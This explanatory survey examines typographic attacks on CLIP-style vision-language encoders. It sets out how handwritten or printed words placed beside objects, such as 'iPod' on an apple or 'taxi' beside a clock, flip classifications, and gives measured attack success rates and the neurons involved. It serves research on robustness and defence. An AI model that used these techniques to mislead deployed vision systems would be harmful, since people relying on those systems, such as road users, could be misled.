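# Text reading and typographic attacks in vision-language models as they scale

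## Image-text encoders, written words and the meanings of scale

An image-text encoder is a pair of neural networks, one for pictures and one for text, that turn their inputs into vectors (lists of numbers) of the same length, so that a program can compare a picture directly with a sentence. The best-known family is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. Google DeepMind released SigLIP in 2023. Engineers use these encoders to label and search pictures and to filter training data. They also use the image encoder in generative vision-language models, which feed its output to a language model to answer questions in words.

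Many web images contain embedded text, meaning words visible in the image itself rather than in its caption. Shop signs, book covers and product labels are examples, and captions often repeat the words printed on them. Encoders trained on these images and captions therefore learn to recognise written words as well as objects. As a result, a handwritten note with the wrong word on it, placed beside an object, can make the model report the word instead of the object. Placing such a word in an image or scene is called a typographic attack. *Read or Ignore?* (Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) traces the first demonstration to 2021, when Goh and colleagues changed CLIP's predictions with short words written on or near objects. The attack requires no access to the model and no computation, since the word can be written by hand.

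### Training on matched and mismatched pairs

CLIP and SigLIP are contrastive encoders, trained to give an image and its own caption similar vectors, and mismatched images and captions dissimilar ones. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). At each training step, the image encoder computes a vector for every image, the text encoder computes one for every caption, and each vector is rescaled to length one. The dot product of two such vectors is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Comparing every image with every caption yields about 1.07 billion similarities, of which only 32,768 belong to true pairs. The training step then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarities of the true pairs and lower the rest.

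With $x_i$ for the vector of picture $i$, $y_i$ for the vector of its caption, $N$ for the number of pairs in the batch and $t$ for a scale factor, the quantity that training minimises is, in the notation of Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*,

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

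Each fraction is a softmax, which turns a list of scores into shares that add up to one. The left-hand fraction is the probability of choosing the correct caption for picture $i$ from all the captions in the batch, and the right-hand one is the probability of choosing the correct picture for caption $i$ from all the pictures. An encoder whose similarities carried no information would give the correct answer a probability of 1 in 32,768, for a loss of about 10.4. The loss approaches zero as the similarities of the true pairs rise further above those of the mismatched pairs. Training also adjusts the scale factor $t$, which Radford and colleagues started at about 14 (1 divided by 0.07) and capped at 100 because larger values made training unstable.

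Zhai and colleagues trained SigLIP to classify each image-caption pair in a batch independently as matched or mismatched, instead of making the pairs compete. Each pair adds $-\log\sigma(z(t\,x\cdot y+b))$ to the loss, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $z$ is $+1$ for a matched pair and $-1$ for a mismatched one, and $b$ is a learned offset. The offset starts at $-10$ so that the mismatched pairs, which are the great majority, do not dominate the first training steps.

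In both versions the only training signal is which caption came with which picture, and neither formula specifies what evidence the encoder should use to match them. If a photograph shows a motel with its name on a neon sign, and the caption begins with that name, recognising the letters distinguishes the picture from the rest of the batch at least as well as recognising a motel does, and better if the batch contains a second motel. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) defines a parrot caption as one that repeats at least one word printed in its image, and describes such captions as a shortcut that lets an encoder satisfy the objective without perceiving the thing in the picture.

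### Naming objects without further training

In zero-shot classification, a trained encoder chooses the label whose text vector is closest to the image vector, without any training on that classification task. The user writes a short sentence for each label, such as "A photo of a clock.", and the text encoder turns each sentence into a vector. The program computes the cosine similarity between the image vector and each label vector, multiplies the results by the scale factor, and applies a softmax to get a probability for each label. Many evaluations average the vectors of several differently worded sentences for each label, which reduces the influence of any one phrasing.

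SigLIP is trained without a softmax over labels, but its users usually apply one when classifying, as *BiCLIP* (2026) explains. The offset $b$ then has no effect, because it adds the same amount to every label's score and cancels. CLIP and SigLIP therefore both choose the label with the highest cosine similarity, and the scale factor only changes how unevenly the probability is spread across labels.

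### The clock marked "taxi"

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, a dataset of real objects photographed next to misleading handwritten notes, illustrate the problem with a clock beside a note that reads "taxi". Given the labels "clock" and "taxi", the model assigns 87.6% to taxi and 12.4% to clock. The illustration does not name the model, so turning these percentages back into cosines takes an assumption about the scale factor. At CLIP's usual value of 100, and with $c$ for the cosine between the image and each label,

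$$\frac{0.876}{0.124}=e^{100\,(c_{\text{taxi}}-c_{\text{clock}})}\quad\Rightarrow\quad c_{\text{taxi}}-c_{\text{clock}}=\frac{\ln 7.06}{100}\approx 0.02$$

A cosine difference of 0.02 thus produces taxi's large lead in percentages. At a scale of 14, where CLIP's training began, the same difference would give taxi only about 57%. Lin and colleagues used one of OpenAI's released CLIP models to compare web pictures without embedded text to their captions, and measured an average cosine of roughly 0.32. The LAION-2B dataset excluded pairs that scored below 0.28. Even a picture and its true caption are far from parallel in this space, and the gap between clock and taxi is about a sixteenth of the 0.32 average.

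A small shift in the image vector can close such a gap. Only movement along the difference between the two label vectors changes the gap between their scores. Suppose the vectors for "clock" and "taxi" have a cosine of 0.8 with each other, which is plausible for two sentences that share all but one word. The difference vector then has length $\sqrt{2-2\times0.8}\approx0.63$, and shifting the image vector by $0.02/0.63\approx0.03$ in the most effective direction produces a tie. That is a turn of less than two degrees. A word on a small piece of paper can therefore change the answer while leaving the rest of what the vector encodes about the picture almost unchanged.

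### Why a written word is a hard case of a spurious cue

A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in the task at hand. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) formalizes this by defining which input features are relevant to solving a task in the intended way. Any correlation between the target and another feature is spurious, however strong it is, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decision on such a correlation. In the survey's running example, a classifier that must tell waterbirds from landbirds learns to use the background, since waterbirds mostly appear in front of water. If the task were to sort the birds by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's shape spurious.

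So "spurious" describes a relation between a feature and a task. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reached a similar conclusion by studying how researchers use the term. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal, but very few of the machine-learning papers they examined used that definition. Researchers instead objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, it failed on new data, a person would not have used it, or it did harm.

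The grass behind a cow is a fairly easy case by these tests, at least the first two. Embedded text is much harder. The letters are the right evidence for reading a road sign but the wrong evidence for naming an object with a false label. Most labels are true, however, so a model that relies on them will do well on ordinary pictures and fail mainly where someone has set out to mislead it. People trust labels too. A sensible observer asked to name the white powder in a jar marked "salt" would rely on the word over the powder's appearance. The clock is different because people can recognise a clock without a label.

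Training a model to ignore backgrounds does little harm if nobody needs the model to report them, but users need the same model to recognise objects and read text, often in the same picture. Waseda and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that must recognise pedestrians while reading traffic signs. They call the ability to decide from context when to read text and when to ignore it "selective text use". To test it, they ask one question about an object and another about the writing in each scene, with and without an added misleading word.

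A contrastive encoder is poorly placed to make that decision because it computes the image vector independently of the labels. Only the wording of the labels specifies the task. Radford and colleagues, for instance, put quotation marks around the word or number when the task was to recognise text, and used "A photo of a …" as their default for objects. The image vector is the same in both cases, so if it encodes both the clock and the letters t-a-x-i, the label "taxi" can match the letters even when the user is asking about the object.

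### Reading ability, text reliance and accuracy drop

Discussions of typographic attacks often conflate three quantities that can change independently. Reading ability is how well a model reads the words in an image when that is its task. Text reliance is how much weight a model gives to text in an image when the text conflicts with the depicted object. Accuracy drop is accuracy on clean images minus accuracy on the same images with a misleading word added, in percentage points. The table shows three hypothetical encoders that all recognise a clock easily.

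| Imaginary encoder | Reading ability | Text reliance | Answer for the clock marked "taxi" | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot make out letters | None | None | Clock | About zero |
| Reads well, and the word outweighs the object | High | High | Taxi | Large |
| Reads well, and the object outweighs the word | High | Low | Clock | Small |

An encoder that cannot read cannot be misled by what a word means, so its perfect record under attack comes from its inability to read. Reading ability is necessary for text reliance but not sufficient, because an encoder that reads well may still not be misled. Evidence that larger models read better therefore does not by itself establish that they rely on text more. A small accuracy drop is also ambiguous, since the top and bottom rows of the table show nearly the same figure for opposite reasons.

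Accuracy drop also depends on how well the model recognises the object. Let $m$ be the lead of the clock label over the taxi label on the clean picture, and $w$ the shift toward "taxi" that the written word causes. The model goes wrong when $w$ exceeds $m$. The 87.6% in the *SCAM* illustration implies that $w-m$ is about 0.02, but does not determine either quantity alone. For example, a small encoder might have $m=0.03$ and $w=0.05$, while a larger one has $m=0.08$ and $w=0.07$. The word causes a larger shift in the larger encoder, yet that encoder answers correctly because its $m$ has increased by even more. Across a whole dataset, the accuracy drop is the share of pictures in which $m$ is positive but smaller than $w$. It can therefore fall even when written words cause larger shifts, and it can rise because object recognition has become less secure.

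Westerhoff and colleagues made their clean images by painting over the word in the colour of the note. This keeps the note in the picture, so the difference in accuracy reflects the writing rather than the paper. They use "susceptibility" loosely, describing one plot in terms of accuracy drop in the text but defining susceptibility in its caption as accuracy on the attacked images. The two measures can rank models differently if the models' accuracy on clean images differs.

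### Four things that researchers call scale

"Scale" covers parameter count, number of training samples, image detail and, in generative models, the size of the language model. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a network, and most people who call a model large mean that it has many of them.

The number of training samples can mean the number of distinct image-caption pairs or the total number processed in training, counting repeats. CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs for 32 epochs, which is 12.8 billion samples by the second count. Larger datasets may also differ from smaller ones in their sources and filters, so comparisons across dataset sizes may partly reflect differences in the kind of data.

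Image detail depends on patch size and resolution. A vision transformer, the network design in most current encoders, cuts the image into square patches and processes each one as a unit. Patch size is the side length of a patch in pixels. An image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 49 patches at a patch size of 32, 196 at 16 and 256 at 14. Raising the resolution to 336 by 336 pixels at a patch size of 14 yields 576. A word 60 pixels wide spans about two patches at a patch size of 32, so several letters share a patch, but it spans four or five at a patch size of 14.

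Released model families seldom vary one kind of scale at a time. In the names of CLIP's vision transformers, such as ViT-B/32, the letter after the hyphen gives the size class and the number gives the patch size. Going from ViT-B/32 to ViT-B/16 quadruples the number of patches but barely changes the parameter count. Going from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14 more than triples the image encoder's parameters and also shrinks the patches. The 336-pixel version of ViT-L/14 takes higher-resolution images and was trained for one extra pass through the data. No step in this series adds only parameters. CLIP's larger ResNets, which use an older convolutional design, increase width, depth and resolution together. A plot of vulnerability against parameter count across such models therefore partly reflects differences in image detail.

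Language-model size applies only to generative models, and it can change while the image encoder stays fixed. The LLaVA models that Westerhoff and colleagues tested have language models of about 7 to 34 billion parameters, and all use the same OpenAI ViT-L/14 encoder at 336 pixels. A larger language model therefore does not improve the information the encoder extracts from the image. However, the language model also receives the user's question, which a contrastive encoder lacks when it computes the image vector, so the language model may be able to discount a written word that the encoder has passed on.

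Researchers disagree about whether encoders rely more on written words as they get more parameters, train on more samples or process images in finer detail, and about how a larger language model affects this reliance. If it does grow, the cause must lie in the training data or the network, and any explanation would also have to account for why reliance on written words might rise while reliance on cues such as texture or background shrinks.

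## Studies of single neurons in CLIP

Looking inside the image encoder is one way to find out why a written word can override an object, and a team at OpenAI did this soon after CLIP's release. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) credit Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first noticing that the model was learning to read. They also credit him with proposing to attack it with misleading words after the team found that it was using text to classify pictures.

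A neuron, or unit, is one of the numbers that a layer of a network computes from an image, and its value is called its activation. The term "multimodal neuron" comes from neuroscience. In 2005 Quiroga and colleagues reported cells in the human brain that each responded to photographs, drawings and the written name of one particular person, such as the actress Halle Berry. Goh and colleagues found units in CLIP's image encoder with the same property. The image encoder never receives the caption, so writing reaches these units only as pixels. For a unit to respond to the printed word "spider", the encoder must have learned to connect letter shapes to a concept.

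The team looked at the final convolutional layer of four CLIP models of different sizes and found multimodal neurons in all of them. Most of the detailed work used RN50x4, a ResNet-50 that OpenAI scaled up fourfold. It has about 2,560 units in that layer.

### How the team worked out what a unit responds to

Goh and colleagues first ran a large set of images through the network and looked at the ones that most strongly activated a given unit. These images alone can mislead, because strong activations are rare and a unit may respond more weakly to other things. For a few units, the team therefore divided the full range of activations into evenly spaced bands, drew a fixed number of images from each, and had a person sort the images into categories without seeing the activations. They sorted about 650 images for a unit that responds to Donald Trump, and more than 90% of those with activations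 above 30 standard deviations were related to him. The unit also responded, more weakly, to people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence. This procedure measures how reliably a strong activation indicates Trump, but it gives little information about how many pictures of him the unit misses, because images with activations near zero vastly outnumber the rest.

Feature visualisation works in the other direction. Instead of searching for images, a program adjusts the pixels of an artificial image step by step until the unit's activation is as high as it can make it. The result shows what the unit is tuned to without depending on which photographs happen to be in a dataset. But a unit that responds to several different things tends to produce either a muddle of all of them or a picture of only one. The team's remedy was to steer the process toward a theme, such as faces, logos or text,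 by maximising

$$f(g(x)) + w^{\top}\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

where $x$ is the image, $g(x)$ stands for the activations in an earlier layer, $f$ computes the unit's activation from them, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. The weights $w$ come from a small classifier that the team trained to tell images of the theme from ordinary photographs. The gradient $\nabla f$ measures how much each earlier activation matters to the unit. The second term therefore rewards features that are typical of the theme and that also raise the unit's activation. If the text theme yields legible words and the face theme yields a matching face, the unit responds to both.

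To isolate writing, the team made images containing only an English dictionary word and ranked the words by how strongly each unit responded. This was the least demanding of the tests and could cover every unit. In RN50x4, for example, 64 units had only place names or similar geographic words among their top five.

To check how typical the clear cases were, the team classified a sample of 50 units by hand. They judged that 76% had one recognisable meaning (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%), 18% responded to several unrelated but recognisable things, and 6% made no sense to them. These figures depend on the researchers' own judgment of what counts as one meaning.

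### The Spider-Man unit and the finance unit

Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh found the first multimodal neuron, unit 244 of RN50x4, while looking through dataset examples. It responds to photographs of spiders and of people in Spider-Man costumes, to comic-book drawings and spider-themed icons, and to the printed word "spider". It also responds to heroes and villains from half a century of Spider-Man comics and films. The team contrasted it with a unit from Inception v1, an older image classifier, that responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings of faces or to text.

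Unit 1330, which OpenAI calls the finance neuron in its announcement of the work, responds to pictures of piggy banks and to a string of dollar signs. Units like this are the reason written text can stand in for an object. Later stages of the network receive only the unit's activation, which can be the same for a piggy bank as for three typed dollar signs.

The same layer also contains units that respond to spelling. One responds to words ending in "-ing", and its response weakens roughly in proportion to the number of letters separating a word from its preferred string. This holds across font sizes and when the text is rotated. Other units mix spelling with meaning. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which have little in common except their first letters. When the researchers compared the whole layer's activations for images of single words, the nearest neighbours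 of "France" included "French" and "Paris" but also "Francis" and "Pairs". The encoder evidently keeps some information about spelling even after it has extracted the meaning.

These features do not seem to depend on the contrastive objective. Goh and colleagues also had an experimental version of CLIP trained to generate captions word by word, and its features looked much the same. Both versions learned from pairs of pictures and captions, which suggests that the features come from the captions. The limits of CLIP's reading ability fit this explanation. OpenAI had filtered the training data to English, and the team found no case in which CLIP connected a word in a non-Latin script to its meaning, although it could recognise which script it was.

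### The first typographic attacks

Goh and colleagues first tested the idea by attaching handwritten labels to ordinary objects, photographing them and asking CLIP to classify the photographs. In the best-known case, CLIP's zero-shot classification labeled a Granny Smith apple with a note reading "iPod" as an iPod. Gizmodo noted that the model was more confident with the note than without it. OpenAI also showed that CLIP classified a poodle with dollar signs printed over it as a piggy bank. According to Vice's *ultra sophisticated computer vision defeated by pen and paper*, the dollar signs had the same effect on a chainsaw, horse chestnuts and vaulted ceilings.

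Handwritten notes are slow to produce, so the team automated the attack to measure how often it works. They printed a short text at the same eight positions on each of 1,000 validation images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. An attack succeeded if the model's top answer changed to the target class, excluding images the model had already put in that class. In one example, the model gave "chihuahua" a 17.5% probability for a photograph of a chihuahua, but gave "pizza" 83.7% after the team printed that word on the image eight times.

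The team ran these tests with zero-shot labels and with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on top of a network whose own parameters stay fixed. For each class $k$ it computes a score

$$s_k=\sum_j w_{kj}\,a_j$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of unit $j$ and $w_{kj}$ is a weight learned from labelled photographs. The probe on RN50x4 classified 74.2% of the images correctly before the attack. The table gives four attacks on it.

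| Target class | Text printed on the image | Share of pixels changed | Images that switched to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | three dollar signs | 7.0% | 36.4% |

The text covers a similar area in every row, but the success rate ranges from 36% to 95%, so the choice of word matters much more than the area it covers. The team's best attack reached 97%.

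The linear probe results are better evidence for shared units than the zero-shot ones. In zero-shot classification, the printed word "iPod" could match the text encoder's vector for the label "iPod" through spelling alone. A linear probe has no text encoder, its classes are only numbers, and it learned its weights from photographs. For the printed word "trash" to raise the score of the waste-container class, the word must produce some of the same activations as a photographed bin. Some bins in ImageNet probably have "trash" written on them, so the probe may have learned part of the connection from the photographs. This explanation is less plausible for "meow" and Siamese cats.

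These success rates are close to a best case for the attacker. The team chose the texts either by looking for units sensitive to particular words or by searching all the ImageNet class names for short ones that worked well. A random word would presumably do worse, and the attack used eight copies of the text, whereas a note on an apple shows it once. The rates also do not measure how much the finance unit, unit 1330, contributes to the piggy-bank error, since dollar signs may affect many other units. Switching off unit 1330 and repeating the attack would measure that directly. In a related check on emotion units, the team artificially raised a unit's activation on a blank image and confirmed that the score of the matching emotion word rose.

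### When the word loses

Informal tests followed within weeks. The blog post *Pixels still beat text* tested CLIP on the small pictures of the CIFAR-10 dataset after adding stickers with handwritten class names. CLIP classified the pictures by the text on the stickers. When each sticker carried the true class, accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%.

Noever and Noever (2021), in *Reading Isn't Believing*, tried a wider range of attacks and compared CLIP with ResNeXt, an image classifier that cannot read. They described CLIP's behaviour as "read first, look later". CLIP classified an apple labelled "bee" as a bee with more than 98% confidence. It also classified an apple labelled "beetle" as a bee, though "beetle" was not among the labels it could choose from. They do not say which CLIP encoder they used. Each result rests on one or a few images, so the results cannot show how often each attack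 works.

The attack's failures show more clearly than its successes what the outcome depends on. A small "bike" written on a picture of a Model T lowered CLIP's confidence but didn't change its answer, while larger lettering that read "mountain bike" did. The words "meat loaf" changed CLIP's answer for an empty crossword grid, but when other words filled the background, they did so only in a dominant font size. Red letters failed on one picture where black letters succeeded. CLIP still labeled a picture of a garden spider correctly, with 81% confidence, despite writing in the web. In terms of the earlier clock example, size, contrast and clutter all change how far the word shifts the image vector.

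CLIP's text transformer processes only the labels, so any reading of text in the picture happens inside the image encoder, where Goh and colleagues found the units. Noever and Noever therefore cannot be right to explain their results by saying that the text transformer dominates the image network.

### The comparison with people

Misleading words also affect people. In the Stroop task, people name the colour in which a word is printed, and they take longer when the word "red" is printed in blue than when it is printed in red. Goh and colleagues gave CLIP the same kind of image and had it choose among labels of the form "my favorite word, written in the color _____". CLIP made errors on a very large share of the mismatched images, whereas people mostly slow down, though they also make somewhat more mistakes. CLIP performs the same amount of computation for every image, so a conflict between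 word and colour can affect its answer but not its speed.

The closer parallel to a typographic attack is picture-word interference, in which people are slower to name or categorise a picture when a word is printed over it. Psychologists have found that the delay is longer when the word is close in meaning to the picture, so "cat" over a dog interferes more than "table" does. The usual explanation is that the word and picture activate meanings in a common store, and that selecting between those meanings is harder when they are similar.

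*Language-biased image classification* (Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues, 2022) tested whether CLIP shows the same pattern. The researchers printed each of 150 words, in red with a white border, on 274 photographs from neuroscience experiments, which gave 41,100 images. Twelve of the words named broad categories, such as "animal", and 138 named specific ones, such as "dog". CLIP then had to choose among either the broad labels or the specific ones. The researchers measured the share of images for which adding the word changed CLIP's label. Their main encoder was ViT-B/32.

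| Word on the image | Choosing a broad label | Choosing a specific label |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | 92.8% | 41.2% |
| Specific | 28.3% | 74.0% |

When the printed word was among the available labels, CLIP changed its answer in 74% to 93% of cases, nearly always to the printed word. When it was not, CLIP still changed its answer in 28% to 41% of cases. Some of the word's meaning carries over into the new answer. When a picture with a specific word on it switched to a different broad label, the new label was the word's category 36% of the time, compared with about 8% for a random choice among 12 labels.

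Lemesle and colleagues found a difference from people when they measured how close the printed word was in meaning to CLIP's original label. They used Word2Vec, a model that gives words with similar uses similar vectors. The closeness was about the same whether or not the label switched. Similar spelling made no difference either. However, CLIP had been less confident in its original label for the images that later switched.

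Lemesle and colleagues compared CLIP with published findings on people rather than testing participants themselves. Those findings measure delays in people who usually answer correctly, while the CLIP figures count changed answers. Comparing average closeness of meaning between two large groups of images could also miss a modest effect. The result makes it unlikely that closeness of meaning is a main cause of CLIP's errors, but it does not rule out a small contribution.

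People can also follow an instruction to ignore the word. Lemesle and colleagues approximated this instruction for CLIP by rewording the labels. With specific words and specific labels, the plain label "a photo of a X" had produced 74% switches. A label that described a red word over a picture of X still produced 63%. The rate fell to 35% only when each label also included the misleading word itself, described as red writing over a picture of X. This is probably because every label then contained the printed word, so the word no longer favoured one label over another. To use such labels against an attack, a defender would have to know the word in advance.

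The word "animal" switched 58% of labels. Among the nonsense controls, the invented words "atipol" and "alipil" switched 27% and 28%, and a random string of consonants switched 18%. Meaningless strings thus produced a third to a half of the effect, so some of it must come from covering part of the object or from the mere presence of letters. Any accuracy drop that researchers measure against a picture without letters includes this component, so it overstates the effect of reading.

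### How much do words and pictures share?

Lemesle and colleagues concluded that CLIP represents written words separately from pictures, which seems to contradict the finding of multimodal neurons. They compared whole image vectors. Adding a word made the vectors of all the pictures more alike, but animals still clustered with animals and faces with faces, whichever word was printed. This alone is weak evidence for separation, because if a word shifts every picture's vector by roughly the same amount in the same direction, the differences between pictures stay roughly the same whatever the word means. Their second comparison is stronger evidence, since pictures with "animal" printed on them did not become especially similar to plain pictures of animals.

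Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, tested this more directly and found a modest overlap. They classified photographs by comparing them with the image encoder's vectors for pictures of printed class names, instead of the text encoder's vectors for those names. ViT-B/32 chose the right name for 10.6% of ImageNet photographs, against 0.1% by chance, and for 15.6% of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, against 0.3% by chance. With ordinary text labels, the same model reached 56.7% and 37.3%. A picture of the word "playground" therefore resembles a playground in CLIP's vector space, though much less than the text encoder's vector for the word does.

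The two findings are compatible if words and pictures share a minority of the image vector and the rest is specific to one or the other. Goh and colleagues had also encountered the specific part. They had to subtract the average over many words before comparing images of words, because all the images had black letters on a white background. Before the subtraction, one pair of words had a cosine similarity of about 0.98.

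Materzyńska and colleagues also showed that CLIP can recognize written strings that have no meaning. They made images of 20,000 random strings of three to eight letters and had the encoder match each image to the correct string among the 20,000. It succeeded for 62% of them, compared with 76% for real words. A learned projection of the 512-dimensional image vector onto 64 dimensions matched images to strings better than the full vector did. Multimodal neurons therefore account for only part of how written words enter the image vector, since the vector also encodes strings with no associated concept.

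### What unit studies can establish about scale

Studies of individual units showed that some units respond to both written and pictured forms of a concept, and that an attacker can exploit this with handwritten text. This work offers little evidence on whether reliance on text grows with scale. Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons in every CLIP model they examined, but they measured attack success only on RN50x4. Their closest comparison across sizes was the share of units whose top words were purely geographic, which was 2.5% in RN50x4 and between 2% and 4% in the other models. They also had trouble, for reasons they could not identify, getting feature visualisation to work on the largest models. This limited one of their main tools on the models where a trend would be most visible.

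Lemesle and colleagues repeated their experiment on five more CLIP encoders, four ResNets and ViT-B/16, to check whether the effect depended on the architecture. They found high switching rates in all of them and reported no ordering by size. All of these encoders learned from the same 400 million image-text pairs, so the training data did not vary in this comparison.

### Later work on units

Later studies complicate the idea that each unit represents one concept. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, studied the vision transformer versions, where a unit can influence the output directly or through attention heads in later layers, which move information between patches. The direct route revealed little about what a unit does, so the researchers measured the route through the later heads. For each unit, this effect was significant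 on fewer than 2% of images, and a single direction in CLIP's vector space described it well. But many units corresponded to several unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars. The researchers used this to generate images that CLIP misclassifies because they contain things that share a unit with the wrong class. Typographic attacks are then one case of a wider weakness, in which CLIP confuses different things that activate the same unit.

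Some influential neurons don't represent concepts. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) identifies a few "register neurons" in OpenAI's CLIP that give some patches unusually large activations. The researchers tested these neurons on RTA-100, a set of about 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading words on them. They used text-recognition software to find the largest piece of writing in each photograph, then used the neurons to move the large activations onto the patches that contained it. This masked the writing, and CLIP classified the objects more accurately.

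Other researchers have studied attention heads instead of single units. *Dyslexify* locates heads in the later half of CLIP's layers that carry information about text in the image into the CLS token, the summary vector from which the encoder computes the image vector. Researchers can switch these heads off and measure the effect on the attack. Goh and colleagues did not run this kind of test on the finance unit.

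## Released encoders of different sizes tested with misleading labels

Goh and colleagues measured attack success on one encoder, RN50x4. Researchers can now test dozens, because OpenCLIP, an open-source reimplementation of CLIP, distributes trained encoders from many groups in a common format. Running them all on the same pictures takes little compute and requires no training. However, the collection was not designed as an experiment, so two encoders of different sizes usually also differ in training data, image resolution or training recipe.

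The image encoders of the vision transformers in the collection have about 86 million parameters at size B, 304 million at L, 632 million at H, 1,013 million at g and 1,845 million at bigG.

### Reading ability by encoder size

The 2021 CLIP paper linked scale to overall performance, but not to reading specifically. Radford and colleagues trained five ResNets spanning a 44-fold range of compute and averaged their zero-shot error over 39 evaluations. The average fell along an almost straight line on logarithmic axes, while the curves for individual tasks were less regular. The paper's text-recognition results came from one encoder, the 336-pixel ViT-L/14, so they don't show how reading changes with model size. That model did well on digitally printed words but recognised only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, on which much simpler classifiers are nearly perfect.

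*Dyslexify* reports reading scores for encoders of five sizes as a side result. It switches off the attention heads that carry written words into the CLS token and measures how much this reduces reading accuracy on IIIT5K, a benchmark of single words cropped from larger pictures. The encoder must pick the right word by zero-shot classification from a list of 50 words (the small lexicon) or 1,000 words (the medium one). The paper gives each score after the heads are switched off, along with the loss, and adding the two gives the unaltered encoder's score.

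| Unaltered encoder | Small lexicon | Medium lexicon |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 55.5% | 29.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | 65.8% | 35.8% |
| ViT-H/14 | 63.5% | 35.0% |
| ViT-g/14 | 65.1% | 37.3% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 74.8% | 45.1% |

All five encoders read far better than chance, which is 2% on the small lexicon and 0.1% on the medium one. The largest encoder reads best and the smallest reads worst. The other three score nearly the same, although g/14 has more than three times the parameters of L/14.

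Image resolution may matter more than encoder size for reading text. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tests SigLIP 2 encoders, released in 2025, by connecting them to a language model. With the same language model, raising the resolution of the largest SigLIP 2 encoder from 256 to 384 pixels increased its score from 39.5 to 50.3 on questions about text in photographs and from 15.9 to 24.6 on questions about documents. At 384 pixels and a patch size of 16, increasing the encoder from about 400 million to about a billion parameters added 5 points on the photograph questions and 2 on the document questions. The scores also depend on the language model, and no test image contained a misleading word, so the results are evidence about reading ability, not about reliance on text.

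### SCAM and the two older photograph sets

Westerhoff and colleagues ran the widest test of text reliance on their SCAM dataset. Nine contributors, each with a different smartphone, photographed objects at home, in shops and on the street. Each photograph shows an object beside a single sticky note with an unrelated English word or short phrase written on it. The 1,162 photographs cover 660 kinds of object and 206 attack words, including road terms such as "no left turn". Each photograph also has a clean version, with the writing painted over, and a synthetic version, with the same word added back to the painted note in a printed typeface and the original ink colour.

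The encoder chooses between two labels, the object and the attack word. For each label, the researchers averaged the text vectors of 32 sentence templates such as "a blurry photo of a …". Guessing would score 50%, so an encoder that scores well below that with the note in view is systematically choosing the attack word. Most encoders reach 97% or more on the clean photographs, so for them the accuracy drop nearly equals the share of photographs with the note on which they choose the attack word.

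Across 99 encoders, handwritten notes lowered accuracy by an average of 26 points and printed ones by 36. For about 85% of the pictures, encoders that scored above 90% on clean photographs chose the object in both the handwritten and printed versions or the word in both. In most of the rest, only the printed word misled them. Handwriting is presumably harder to read, so some encoders may resist the handwritten notes because they cannot make out the letters. Accuracy also fell as the note filled more of the picture.

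Two smaller collections serve as a check. PAINT has 110 photographs of 89 objects with 87 attack words. RTA-100 has 1,000 pictures covering 100 objects and 100 words. Published descriptions of RTA-100 disagree. *Dyslexify* describes handwritten sticky notes throughout, while *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixture of real and synthetic attacks from many sources. Neither collection has clean versions of its pictures, so only accuracy under attack is available, not the drop from clean accuracy.

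Westerhoff and colleagues plotted the encoders' accuracy on SCAM against parameter count and saw no noticeable correlation. They found that OpenAI's own encoders were much more vulnerable than the others at every size. Their appendix lists each encoder's training data, which allows comparisons between encoders that differ in fewer respects. The accuracy drops below are for handwritten notes unless the text mentions printed ones.

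How much of a difference between two encoders could be luck in the choice of photographs? For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ pictures, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which is 1.4 points for an accuracy of 65% on SCAM, 1.6 points for 55% on RTA-100 and 4.7 points for 55% on PAINT. Since all encoders saw the same SCAM photographs, a gap of 4 points or more there is unlikely to come from sampling, whereas one of a point or two means little.

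### The same architecture with more training

Thirteen of the 99 encoders are ViT-B/32 models trained on only 13 million or 128 million samples. They come from DataComp, a 2023 benchmark by Gadre and colleagues in which entrants choose the training data while the model and recipe stay fixed. Neither handwritten notes nor printed words had any effect on these encoders, and the drops from the handwritten notes were between −1.7 and +0.6 points. The encoders trained on 13 million samples named 73% to 76% of the clean objects correctly, and those trained on 128 million named 88% to 91%. They had learned to recognise many objects, evidently before they learned to read. This is an inference from the absence of any effect, since no one has published their reading scores.

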